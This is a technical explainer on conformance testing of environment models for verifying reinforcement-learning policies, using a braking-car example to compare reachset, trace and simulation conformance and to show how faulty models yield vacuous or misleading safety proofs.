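# Conformance testing of the environment models used to verify learned policies

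## What a multi-step safety query assumes about the environment

Conformance testing of an environment model compares a mathematical model with the simulator or machine it describes, to find out whether a safety proof about the model also holds for that simulator or machine. It is needed for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. The trained controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that maps what it observes (distances, speeds, recent measurements) to an action. Nobody can tell how such a network will behave by reading its weights, so researchers have built tools that prove statements about its behavior. These statements can concern a single decision or a stretch of time, such as "the car never comes closer than two meters to the obstacle". Proving a statement about a stretch of time also requires a model of the environment, because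 what the policy observes next depends on how the environment responded to its last action.

A verification tool needs a mathematical description of everything outside the policy, called an environment model, which an engineer writes. The model should cover the target system, which may be a physical machine or a simulator. A proof about the policy and model together applies to the target system only if every behavior of the target system is also a behavior of the model, a condition called containment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) builds containment into its definition of multi-step verification, which presupposes dynamics that are known or can be approximated conservatively. The survey also lists containment among the open problems, since most methods assume accurate dynamics while real systems face model mismatch,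 disturbances and changing conditions.

### The closed loop and the unrolled query

The policy and the environment form a loop. At each step, the policy π takes the state s and outputs an action a = π(s), and the environment then moves to a next state s'. The environment model describes this move by a transition relation T, the set of all triples (s, a, s') that the model allows. T is a relation rather than a function because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, depending on wind, road surface or other traffic.

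A common way to write T is an equation plus a bounded disturbance. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the possible next states as x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ. F describes the dynamics, u is the neural network, the matrix B feeds its output into the state, and δ is the length of a time step. The disturbance ε may be any element of a fixed uncertainty set E, which represents everything the modeler admits not knowing.

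To ask about k steps, a tool copies the policy and the transition relation k times and chains the copies together. With I for the initial states and B now standing for the bad states, the unrolled query asks whether there are states s₀, …, sₖ such that

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, π(s₀), s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, π(sₖ₋₁), sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

If some run of the model reaches a bad state within k steps, the solver returns SAT and gives the states in that run as a counterexample. Otherwise, it returns UNSAT.

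### A braking car

The following model is small enough to check by hand. A car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is d meters, its speed is v meters per second, and each step lasts 0.5 seconds:

d' = d − 0.5v

v' = max(0, v − 0.5u + w), with |w| ≤ 0.1

The action u is the braking deceleration in m/s², and w is a disturbance that represents slopes, gusts and slightly uneven brakes. The maximum with zero keeps the car from rolling backward. T consists of all triples ((d, v), u, (d', v')) for which some w in the permitted range satisfies both equations. The car starts at d = 10 and v = 4. The policy coasts (u = 0) when d > 6.5 and brakes (u = 4) when d ≤ 6.5. A real policy would be a network, and it would behave the same way if it scored "brake" as 6.5 − d and "coast" as 0, chose the higher score, and braked on ties. The property to verify is that d ≥ 2 at every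 step.

The worst run has w = 0.1 at every step. A positive w raises the speed, so the car uses up distance faster. The policy always starts to brake at step 2, whatever the disturbance, because the car is at exactly 8 m after one step and between 5.95 and 6.05 m after two.

| Step | d (m) | v (m/s) | Action u (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.95 | 4.2 | 4 |
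| 3 | 3.85 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |

The car stops at 2.5 m and stays there, so the query is UNSAT for k = 5 and every larger k.

The distance equation is simplified to use the speed at the start of the step for the whole step. This scheme is called forward Euler integration, and Akinwande and colleagues also use it to turn continuous benchmark systems into stepwise ones. A car that slowed smoothly during the half second would cover 1.5 m in its first braking step, but the model predicts 2 m. Such a car would already violate containment, although the error is on the safe side. The example's target system is therefore a simulator that uses the same distance equation, so that only the speed can differ from the model.

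### How solvers answer the query

The solvers that first made such queries practical are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. Most of the networks in question use the ReLU function, max(0, x), as their only nonlinear part. Each ReLU has two phases. Its output equals its input when the input is at least zero, and is zero when the input is at most zero. If the phase of every ReLU is fixed and the transition relation is linear, only linear inequalities remain, which the classical simplex method can settle. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, runs simplex while temporarily allowing violated ReLU constraints, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only where repair keeps failing. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*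 (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) describes Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, which also works by case analysis and can divide a query into independent parts that run in parallel. If every case is infeasible, the solver returns UNSAT. Marzari and colleagues class both solvers' method as sound and complete, meaning that its verdicts are correct for the formula it receives and that, with enough time, it always reaches one. The braking model fits this format directly, since the max in its speed equation is itself a ReLU.

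*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) notes that verifying t consecutive decisions by a network with n nodes, rather than one, raises the worst-case complexity from 2ⁿ to 2 to the power t·n. Their tool, whiRL, nonetheless applied the approach to policies from reinforcement learning, among them Aurora, which decides how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. The version of Aurora that Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) verified with whiRL 2.0 and Marabou, in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is small. It reads three statistics for each of its last ten rate changes, 30 numbers in all, and has a single hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. The transition relation mostly shifts this history, dropping the oldest set of statistics, keeping the other nine, and adding a new one for the computer network's response.

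Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. In their variant of the unrolled query, the solver can start from any state and searches for k consecutive states without the desired reaction. If no such sequence exists, every infinite run must include the reaction. The proof for excellent conditions needed k = 2 and took a few seconds, while the proof for poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

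Later work has gone in two directions. One is to ask only about single decisions. Zangooei and colleagues do this for Aurora and for Pensieve, a policy that picks the resolution of streamed video, with Marabou as one of three solvers. They ask, for instance, whether a small change in the measurements can cause a large jump in the chosen resolution. Such queries need no transition relation, so they assume nothing about how the environment reacts, but they also cannot express a stopping distance. For example, "the policy commands full braking whenever d ≤ 6.5" is true of the braking car even if its brakes don't work.

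Akinwande and colleagues address the same multi-step question with a different algorithm, CLIPPER, which computes bounds on the whole unrolled loop and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. On 12 instances from the tool competition ARCH-COMP 2025, it certified six of the eight whose specifications hold, including 50 steps of a cruise control system with six state variables in half a second. CLIPPER can thus handle horizons that were difficult for solvers in 2021, for systems of modest size, but it still makes the same assumption about the environment.

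### Why UNSAT carries over to the target system

Suppose the solver has returned UNSAT for k steps. Let x₀, x₁, …, xₖ be any run of the target system under the policy π, with x₀ among the initial states. If T contains (xᵢ, π(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) for every i below k, then no state of the run is bad.

We prove by induction on j that x₀, …, xⱼ is a run of the model for every j from 0 to k. This is true for j = 0 because x₀ is an initial state. Suppose it is true for some j below k. The target system moves from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁ under the action π(xⱼ), and by assumption the triple (xⱼ, π(xⱼ), xⱼ₊₁) lies in T, so appending xⱼ₊₁ gives another run of the model. Therefore x₀, …, xₖ is a run of the model. If one of these states were bad, the sequence would satisfy the unrolled query and the answer would have been SAT.

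The target system will normally have state that the model omits, such as the temperature of the brakes or a command that has not yet reached them. The argument still holds if xᵢ stands for the variables in the model, the policy reads nothing else, and T allows every next state the target system can produce, whatever values the omitted variables take.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses the same principle in a logic for systems that mix software and physics. If program A can make only transitions that program B can also make, a safety proof for B transfers to A. This step-by-step containment is strict, and weaker relations can be enough for some properties. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys such "conformance relations", and the next section covers the choice among them.

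The proof uses T only at the states that the target system reaches under this policy, and only for the action the policy takes there. The braking model may be badly wrong about emergency stops at 30 m/s, or about braking at a distance of 9 m, without affecting the proof, because this policy never brings the car into those situations. Some definitions make this restriction explicit. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) includes an "operating domain" in its description of a system and assumes that the system will remain in that domain.

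The states that the target system reaches are not known in advance, but a tester can look for the first violation of containment by checking only states that the model reaches. If a run has a step outside T, all steps before the first such step lie in T, so by the induction above, the model also reaches the state where that step begins. For the braking car, the model's reachable states all have d between 2.5 and 10 and v no higher than 4.2. However, the evidence applies to only one policy. A retrained policy that waits until 5 m before it brakes will visit other states, and tests made for the old policy may not cover them.

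### Models that allow too much

A model that allows everything the target system can do, and more, is an over-approximation. The induction still holds for the target system, because every real run is also a run of the model, and the solver has ruled out any run of the model that reaches a bad state.

Verification tools also rely on over-approximation internally. A solver for linear constraints cannot represent a cosine, so *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) bounds each nonlinear function above and below with piecewise-linear functions and gives the solver the region between them. Amir and colleagues let the user drop input fields that seem irrelevant, which merges many states into one and adds transitions. In both cases, UNSAT for the looser problem implies UNSAT for the original.

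Surplus behavior makes the query less precise because a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that the model allows the run but the target system could never produce it. Widening the disturbance in the braking model from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the worst run stop at 1.5 m, so the query becomes SAT, although a car whose disturbances stay below 0.1 is as safe as before. The same problem takes another form in tools that compute bounds. When CLIPPER's reachable sets overlap the bad states, Akinwande and colleagues report the result as inconclusive rather than unsafe.

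A safety proof therefore depends on two inclusions. The solver's abstraction must contain T, which the tool's developers prove, and T must contain the target system, which is usually supported only by the modeler's judgment. *Polyhedral Enclosures* uses a unicycle car as its running example, with an uncertainty set that is zero for both coordinates and the steering angle, and ±0.0001 for the velocity. A benchmark for comparing solvers can reasonably be that tight. A proof over this set would cover a simulator that runs the same equations, but a physical car would almost certainly leave the set within a few steps.

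### Why a missing behavior leaves no mark

If one transition relation contains another, every solution of the unrolled query for the smaller relation is also a solution for the larger one. Deleting triples from T can therefore turn SAT into UNSAT, but not the reverse. If the modeler forgets something the target system can do, the query gets easier to refute and the safety verdict easier to obtain.

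The solver correctly decides the formula it receives, but it returns the same UNSAT whether the environment model is faithful or defective. Modeling mistakes that produce spurious counterexamples do get noticed, because SAT comes with a concrete run that an engineer can inspect or replay on the target system. This asymmetry also affects how people revise their models. Zangooei and colleagues correctly note that a user who considers a counterexample unrealistic can exclude it by narrowing the bounds of the query. Each such correction removes behavior from the model. If the counterexample was in fact realistic, the correction removes behavior that the proof should have covered, and the next query will return a falsely reassuring UNSAT.

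Now suppose the brakes in the example act one step late and there is no disturbance (w = 0). The car passes 8 m and reaches 6 m at 4 m/s, where the policy commands u = 4. The brakes are still carrying out the previous command, 0, so half a second later the car is at 4 m and still moving at 4 m/s. Then the brakes respond, and the car reaches 2 m at 2 m/s and stops at 1 m, one meter inside the forbidden zone.

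Four of the five steps in this run lie in T. The exception starts at 6 m, where the model allows a next speed between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s but the car's next speed is 4 m/s. That step takes the car to a state, 4 m away at 4 m/s, that no run of the model reaches. The model's transitions from that state are accurate, but the solver never uses them. The UNSAT answer for the braking query is still correct, but it does not apply to this car. Such errors are plausible in practice. Prebet and colleagues found a driving simulator in which the action named "brake" could speed the car up, one of several recorded failures that a later section covers.

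In the extreme case where T is empty, no sequence of one or more steps satisfies the query, so the answer is UNSAT whatever the bad states are. The solver would confirm that the car keeps a distance of 2 m, or even 1,000 m. Such an UNSAT is vacuous because the model has no runs.

A small modeling slip can have the same effect as an empty transition relation. Suppose the modeler replaces the max in the speed equation with v' = v − 0.5u + w and the requirement v' ≥ 0. The two versions look equivalent, but a car moving at 0.4 m/s under full braking would need a next speed of −1.5 m/s or less. The requirement forbids this, so the state has no successor. After four steps, every run of the model is at 0.4 m/s or less and ends there. The query for k = 5 is therefore UNSAT for every property, including "the car never comes closer than 9 m", which the car violates in its first half second.

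This is easy to check by removing the bad-state condition from the query and using the solver to determine whether the model has any run of k steps. The answer should be SAT, and UNSAT means that the constraints contradict one another. The check should use the encoded formula itself, not a separate simulation script, since the mistake may be in the encoding. It also helps to run the safety query at every length from 1 upward, much as whiRL 2.0 raises k one step at a time. The absurd claim about 9 m would then fail at k = 1, where the car is already at 8 m.

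The check is coarse because a model passes if even one run survives. With the faulty speed equation and k = 4, it returns SAT even though the model has by then lost every run whose speed at step 3 was below 1.9 m/s. It is safer to write T as a formula that yields a next state for every state, action and disturbance, with a non-empty disturbance set, so that dead ends cannot occur. The original braking model has this form and passes the check at every length. It still contains no run in which the brakes act late, and only a run of the target system could reveal that.

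## Choosing what the model must match: states, traces or reachable sets

The argument that an UNSAT result also holds for the target system depends on every step of that system lying in the transition relation. A tester can check this directly only by recording the full state at every step. This is possible in a simulator, but on a physical car or robot the tester can record only what the sensors measure. Control theorists and software testers have therefore defined weaker forms of containment, called conformance relations, some of which compare much less than the full state.

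The chosen conformance relation should be permissive enough to relate many systems, yet strong enough to transfer the properties of interest, according to *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018), which includes a draft of the survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*. If the relation is too strict, the modeler has to widen the uncertainty set until the solver starts to find spurious counterexamples. If it is too weak, the solver's UNSAT result does not apply to the target system, even though every conformance test passes.

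### Three forms of containment

A test case consists of an initial state and a sequence of inputs, here the actions u₀, u₁ and so on, which the tester applies to both the model and the target system. Either may respond in several ways, since disturbances vary from run to run. Let xₖ be the state at step k and yₖ the output, meaning whatever the tester records at that step. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define three relations, each of which must hold for every test case under which the target system can operate:

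- Simulation conformance: every joint sequence of states and outputs that the target system can produce is one that the model can produce. In symbols, Traces(x, y; target) ⊆ Traces(x, y; model).
- Trace conformance: every sequence of outputs that the target system can produce is one that the model can produce, or Traces(y; target) ⊆ Traces(y; model).
- Reachset conformance: at each step k, every output that the target system can produce is one that the model can produce at that step, or Yₖ(target) ⊆ Yₖ(model), where Yₖ is the reachable set of outputs.

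The list runs from strictest to weakest. A model that reproduces a sequence of states and outputs also reproduces the outputs alone, and a model that reproduces a whole output sequence also reproduces each output at its own step. The reverse implications do not hold in general. However, a deterministic system with a single initial state has only one run per test case, and Rausch and Oehlerking note that the three relations are then equivalent.

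Trace and reachset conformance differ only in the order of two quantifiers. Under trace conformance, for every target trace there is a model trace that agrees with it at every step. Under reachset conformance, for every target trace and every step there is a model trace that agrees with it at that step, so different model traces may match different steps.

The braking car can pass a reachset test but fail a trace test. Suppose the tester logs only the speed during the first two steps, while the car coasts. The model allows 3.9 to 4.1 m/s after one step and 3.8 to 4.2 m/s after two. If the logged speeds are 4, 4.1 and 3.8 m/s, the car passes the reachset test because each speed lies in its range. It fails the trace test because the model allows a car coasting at 4.1 m/s to have a speed of only 4.0 to 4.2 m/s one step later.

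If the tester also logs the distance, even a reachset test detects the jump. After two steps the car is at 5.95 m, where the model allows no speed below 4.0 m/s. Reachable sets therefore keep the relations between quantities at the same step and lose only those between steps.

Trace conformance can also miss errors in state variables that the test doesn't compare. Suppose the wheels lock when the car brakes, and the car slides past the two-meter line while the wheel-speed sensor reports 4, 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 m/s. The log passes a trace test on speed because the model produces the same speeds without disturbance. A simulation test would catch the fault, because a model car at 4 m with a speed of 2 m/s is at 3 m one step later and stays there.

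The car with late brakes from the previous section fails under all three relations, but sooner under some than others. If speed is logged, the failure appears at step 3, when the car is moving at 4 m/s and the model allows at most 2.3 m/s. If only distance is logged, it appears at step 4, when the car is at 2 m and the model allows 2.7 to 3.3 m.

Older definitions of simulation also cover systems with different kinds of state. They require target states to be paired with model states so that, from any pair, the model can match any step the target system takes and the resulting states are also paired. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff pair each state only with itself, which is simpler and suits an environment model that shares its variables with the target system.

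The general definition can distinguish systems with identical traces. Rausch and Oehlerking illustrate this with oscillators that cross zero every half period and all have the same reachable sets. In one model, the oscillator can change course at a crossing, but its next half-wave is fixed in advance, while in another the next half-wave is fixed only at the crossing. Both produce the same output sequences, but the first cannot simulate the second, because once its next half-wave is fixed, it can no longer match both of the second model's options. This matters for properties about which options remain open in a state, but not for safety properties, which concern one run at a time.

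### What each relation transfers, and what to record

Reachset conformance transfers statements of the form "at step k, the output is never in the set Bₖ" from the model to the target system. The model's reachable set contains the target system's, so if Bₖ does not overlap the model's set, it cannot overlap the target system's. For a given input sequence, no weaker relation transfers all such statements. If the target system can produce an output at step k that the model cannot, then the statement in which Bₖ is everything outside the model's reachable set holds for the model but fails for the target system. *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) proposed the relation for this purpose, as a condition weaker than trace inclusion that still transfers safety.

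Reachset conformance testing has modest data requirements. Each recorded output needs a time stamp and a known test case, but the log can have gaps because the test examines each step separately. The requirements on the model are stricter because someone has to compute its reachable sets. Rausch and Oehlerking therefore list reachset conformance as a relation between a black-box target system and a model whose equations are known.

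Trace conformance also transfers properties that link different steps, such as the deadline "the speed falls below 1 m/s within two seconds of the first brake command". Reachset conformance does not guarantee this transfer. For example, the model satisfies "while coasting, the speed never changes by more than 0.1 m/s in one step", but the car that produced 4, 4.1, 3.8 violates it, even though that log passed the reachset test. Linear temporal logic and its timed variants can express such properties. The tester needs the inputs and the unbroken output sequence of each run, and does not need either system's equations.

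Simulation conformance also covers properties of the state and requires state measurements. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give a high-fidelity simulator as an example of a system where these measurements are available. Rausch and Oehlerking regard simulation conformance mainly as a tool for formally comparing two known models, because states are usually hard to measure on hardware.

Full state measurements also simplify the test. The state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so the tester can restart the model at each measured state and check only the next step. This splits a run of n steps into n one-step test cases. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff prove that a model which passes all of them reproduces the whole run, provided that the uncertainty it allows at each step of the run includes the uncertainty it allowed in the one-step test. The braking model meets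 this condition because w has the same range at every step. Their proof links the single steps in sequence, much like the induction in the previous section.

Sometimes the tester can calculate unmeasured parts of the state from the outputs. In the braking example, the simulator and the model share the equation d' = d − 0.5v, so the tester can recover each speed from two successive distances as v = 2(d − d'). A trace test on distance is then as strict as a simulation test, except that it can't check the speed at the last step. Looking for such equations first may save the tester from installing another sensor.

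### Input-output conformance in software testing

The standard conformance relation in software testing, input-output conformance or ioco, is much like trace conformance. It goes back to the computer scientist Jan Tretmans, and requires that after any sequence of inputs and outputs in the specification, the implementation produces only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output, so a program that hangs when the specification requires a reply fails. The relation also assumes that the implementation accepts every input at any time.

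The hioco relation extends ioco to hybrid systems, which mix discrete events with continuous motion. *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khakpour and Mousavi, 2015) describes the underlying models, in which a run consists of discrete actions and trajectories. A trajectory gives the values of the continuous variables over an interval of time. A tester observes only these actions and trajectories, not the states, so hioco suits a target system that can only be watched from outside.

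Rausch and Oehlerking treat ioco as the counterpart of trace conformance for systems that distinguish inputs from outputs. They found trace conformance under many other names, including language inclusion, behavioral inclusion and refinement. Most of these relations require exact agreement, but some versions allow differences within a tolerance.

### Why reachset conformance fails under feedback

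For plain safety properties, Rausch and Oehlerking recommend reachset conformance because, they argue, the alternatives are stricter than necessary and make it harder to obtain a conformant model. This is good advice when the input sequence is fixed in advance. But a policy chooses each input after seeing earlier outputs, and the advice can then fail, as a two-step example shows.

Let w be a disturbance that is either −1 or 1, and let u be an input that takes effect between the two outputs.

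| | Target system | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First output y₁ | w | w |
| Second output y₂ | −w + u | w + u |
| Possible y₂ for a fixed u | u − 1 or u + 1 | u − 1 or u + 1 |
| Possible y₂ under the policy u = −y₁ | −2 or 2 | 0 |

For every fixed u, the reachable sets of the two systems are equal at both steps, so the model is reachset-conformant. Under the policy u = −y₁, the model always ends at w − w = 0, while the target system ends at −w − w, which is 2 or −2. If the bad states are those with |y₂| ≥ 1, the unrolled query returns UNSAT although every run of the target system reaches a bad state. More reachset tests with fixed inputs would not reveal this mismatch, because the relation they test holds.

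The reachable sets omit the link between the two outputs. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff show the same problem with a pendulum that hangs at rest until a disturbance shifts its angle by a or −a. The angular velocity is still zero, so the next measured angle equals the first. The reachable set at each step is {−a, a}, and picking one angle from each set can give the sequence a, −a, which the pendulum cannot produce. In the feedback example, every run of the target system with u = 0 likewise combines outputs from the model's reachable sets, but none is a trace of the model.

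Trace conformance is strong enough for feedback, where the policy chooses its actions based on the system's outputs. In any run of the target system under the policy, the actions form an input sequence, so by trace conformance the model has a run with the same actions and outputs. Given those outputs, the policy would choose those same actions. The model's run is therefore also a run under the policy, and the unrolled query covers it. If that run is bad, the query returns SAT.

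This argument requires that the recorded outputs include everything the policy reads and everything the property mentions, and that conformance hold for the input sequences the policy generates. For the car with locked wheels, logging only wheel speed violates the first condition, because both the policy and the property concern distance.

Under reachset conformance, the argument fails where it needs a single model run to match the target at all steps. In the target run with w = 1, y₁ = 1, u = −1 and y₂ = −2. With u = −1, the model can produce y₁ = 1 only if w = 1, which gives y₂ = 0. It can produce y₂ = −2 only if w = −1, but then y₁ = −1 and the policy would have chosen u = 1.

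A tester can avoid the problem by comparing complete closed loops, with the policy inside both systems. The policy's actions are then no longer free inputs, so reachset conformance between the loops is enough to transfer a safety property. In the example, such a test fails on the first run, since neither 2 nor −2 lies in {0}. However, the evidence covers only one policy, so retraining means testing again.

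### The theorem that reachset conformance survives feedback

A theorem in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this example. Under the theorem, a system model assembled from reachset-conformant component models is also reachset-conformant. The theorem covers components in series, components in parallel, and a feedback loop in which the input at each step depends only on outputs from earlier steps. Applying it repeatedly extends the result to any block diagram built from these three patterns.

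If a product has N components and each comes in k versions, testing every assembled system takes kᴺ analyses. Testing the components separately takes only N·k analyses, and different teams can do them before the product exists.

The two-step example seems to meet all the conditions for a feedback loop, yet the model's loop reaches only 0 while the target system's loop reaches −2 and 2. This happens because of how the proof computes a loop's reachable sets. It takes the component's set of possible outputs at each earlier step and treats these sets as independent. It applies the feedback rule to every combination of values from them to get a set of input sequences, then runs the component on each sequence and collects the outputs at the current step. An action can therefore be paired with a different disturbance from the one that produced the output it was computed from.

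When the output sets are computed this way, soundness follows by induction over the steps. If the model's output sets contain the target system's up to step k − 1, the policy generates from them every input sequence it can generate from the target's. Reachset conformance of the component ensures that, for each of these sequences, the model's output set at step k contains the target's. Any additional input sequences can only enlarge the model's set.

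In the example, y₁ can be −1 or 1, so the policy can choose 1 or −1. Pairing each action with each value of w gives y₂ = −2, 0 or 2. This set contains both outcomes of the target system, so a verifier that uses it will not report the system as safe. For components in parallel, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say explicitly that combining whole sets ignores the coupling between components and yields a sound over-approximation. The feedback result should be read the same way, because it holds for sets computed as in the proof but not for the exact reachable sets of the model's loop.

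The same caution applies to components in series. Suppose the outputs of the example, with u = 0, feed a second component that computes y₁ − y₂. The exact result for the model is 0, while the target system gives −2 or 2. The paper's series experiment, on an automotive brake test bench, avoids this problem. It joined a neural-network model of the hydraulic unit to a model of the friction between pad and disk. In the friction model, the braking torque at each step depends on the pressure at that step, not on earlier pressures, so losing the link between successive pressures does no harm. The experiment did not include a feedback loop.

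For the braking car, treating states and actions as independent does not change the worst stop at first. The policy always starts to brake at step 2, so each step has only one possible action.

If the braking threshold is 6.0 m instead of 6.5 m, some runs brake at step 2 and others coast for one more step, because the car is then between 5.95 and 6.05 m away. In the model's worst actual run, the car is just beyond 6.0 m at step 2, coasts, and stops slightly more than 0.5 m from the obstacle. The calculation with independent sets also lets a car at 5.95 m coast, which this policy never does, and so puts the worst stop at 0.25 m. Both results violate the two-meter limit, but if the requirement were to stay at least 0.4 m away, only the exact calculation could prove that the car meets it.

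### Which verifier needs which relation

The conformance relation to require therefore depends on whether the verifier tracks which run led to each action. An SMT solver such as Marabou does, because the variable for an output in an unrolled query appears in both the policy's copy and the transition relation, and the solver must give it the same value in both. Such a query needs trace conformance for the quantities that the policy and the property use, or simulation conformance if those quantities make up the full state.

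The same requirement applies to tools like CLIPPER, which compute bounds on the whole unrolled loop. Their reachable sets may be larger than the exact ones, but they don't necessarily include every pairing of a state with an action from another run. A reachset-conformant model is enough for simpler tools that compute the set of possible states, pass the whole set of outputs to the policy, and combine every state with every resulting action.

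Tool developers have good reason to avoid these artificial combinations, which enlarge the sets and make safe systems look unsafe. But a new version of a tool that preserves more of the link between states and actions may prove more properties, and the old reachset tests may no longer justify applying its proofs to the target system. Users who rely on reachset conformance therefore need to know how the tool handles the policy's input, and to check again after an upgrade.

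### What the stricter relations cost

The usual argument for a weak relation is that a strict one leads to a looser model, about which the solver can prove less. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff measured this cost with their framework ConfID, which keeps a model's equations and fits the smallest uncertainty set, within a chosen family, that makes the recorded runs conform. They fitted a separate model for each relation on three systems:

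- a simulated pendulum, 5% longer than the one in the model
- a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with 5% more mass and rotational inertia than the model assumes
- a KUKA KR300 R2500 industrial robot arm, for which they used measured data

Each fit used 200 recorded runs, and the researchers repeated it for 50 random draws of the data. Each run had ten steps of 0.05 s for the simulated systems and five steps of 0.1 s for the robot. After each fit, the researchers checked how many of 100 unseen runs the model could reproduce. The table gives the averages for the two simulated systems.

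| Model fitted for | Pendulum: output traces reproduced | Pendulum: states and outputs reproduced | Quadrotor: output traces reproduced | Quadrotor: states and outputs reproduced | Quadrotor: relative set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trace conformance | 98% | 5% | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |

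On the pendulum, the models fitted for reachset conformance covered 99% of the unseen runs when Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff checked each step separately, as that relation requires. The same models reproduced none of the unseen traces, although their reachable sets were almost the same size as those of the trace-conformant models. The researchers report the same pattern across all three systems.

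This may be because different kinds of uncertainty can produce similar reachable sets. A constant error in the starting angle and new measurement noise at every step may widen the pendulum's sets by about the same amount. Only the noise lets the model follow a jagged measured sequence, but a reachset fit doesn't favor noise over the constant error.

Modelers can remove the distinction between reachset and trace conformance by choosing the uncertainty differently. One baseline model follows a fixed predicted trajectory and adds an independent output error at each step. Any combination of outputs from its reachable sets is then a possible trace, so reachset conformance implies trace conformance. On the quadrotor, this model had reachable sets 1.30 times as large as the reachset-conformant model's, compared with 1.01 times for ConfID's trace-conformant model.

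Simulation conformance enlarged the quadrotor's reachable sets by a factor of 1.67 per output dimension. The quadrotor has two outputs, its horizontal and vertical position, so the sets cover roughly 2.8 times the area. There is no corresponding figure for the robot, because the bounds on its linearization error diverged over several steps. As an illustration, multiplying the braking car's disturbance bound by 1.67 would move its worst stop from 2.5 m to about 2.17 m. The two-meter property would still hold, with about a third of its former margin.

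Stricter relations were sometimes faster to fit. For the quadrotor with 200 runs of 20 steps, the reachset fit took 98 seconds on average, the trace fit about 5 seconds and the simulation fit about 1 second.

These results undermine the case for reachset conformance as a default when unbroken output logs are available. Trace conformance required sets that were almost no larger, and it also covers feedback. The evidence comes from short runs, and from simulated systems that differ from their models by only a few percent. None of the experiments involved a learned policy, so the increase in set size could be greater for a longer unrolled query.

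Some projects compare the model with a simulator and then the simulator with the physical machine. If both comparisons use the same set of inputs, trace conformance in each implies trace conformance between the model and the machine. Rausch and Oehlerking point out that this implication can otherwise fail, because the more abstract system in each comparison determines which inputs are considered. Testers should therefore run both the simulator and the machine on the actions that the policy may command.

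The following table matches common verification tasks to the weakest suitable relation.

| Verification task | Relation to demand | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input sequence, with a bad set for each step | Reachset conformance | Time-stamped outputs; gaps are acceptable |
| Policy in the loop, with a tool that combines every state with every possible action at each step | Reachset conformance | Time-stamped outputs under the input sequences the policy may generate |
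| One fixed policy, with the complete closed loops compared and a bad set for each step | Reachset conformance of the loops | Time-stamped outputs under that policy, recorded anew after retraining |
| Unrolled query or bounds on the whole loop, where the policy and property use only recorded outputs | Trace conformance | Unbroken output sequences and the actions |
| Property that links several steps, such as a deadline for stopping | Trace conformance | Unbroken output sequences and the actions |
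| Unrolled query where the policy or property uses the full state | Simulation conformance | Full state and action at every step |

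## Checking a recorded run against the model

Once the signals are on file, the tester has to find out whether the model could have produced them. Rausch and Oehlerking call this conformance checking, and separate it from the harder job of choosing which runs to record. The check has four steps:

1. Map every logged signal to a variable of the model.
2. Put all signals on one clock and take one value of each per model step.
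3. Insert these values into the transition relation as constants.
4. Ask a solver whether some permitted disturbance satisfies the remaining constraints.

For models that mix discrete switching with continuous motion, no algorithm can carry out step 4 in every case. However, Rausch and Oehlerking found that models of physical processes can often take a form that makes this step easy. For their test car, this step meant checking whether numbers lay in intervals. Steps 1 and 2 need at least as much care, because an error in either can create a mismatch or hide one.

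### Mapping and aligning the signals

The mapping has to specify units, signs and reference points, and sometimes requires a calculation. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes several checks from UnCoVerCPS, a research project on verifying software-controlled machines. One check compared a simple wind turbine model with a detailed simulator called FAST. The model's state includes the velocity of the tower top, but the extracted data contained the bending moment at the tower's base, so the team computed the velocity from that moment and the tower's deflection. The team also replaced the simulator's three-dimensional wind field with an average over the rotor, so the effect of a gust that hits only one side of the rotor has to count as a disturbance.

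Aerts, Reniers and Mousavi, in *Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that the software which translates between model variables and real signals is often very complex and hard to verify, and that it needs accurate timing. On the car that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used in UnCoVerCPS, position and acceleration arrived 100 times per second over one data bus, while wheel speeds and the steering angle arrived over another at different rates. If a car brakes at 4 m/s², a clock error of 50 ms changes the logged speed by 0.2 m/s, which is twice the disturbance the braking model allows.

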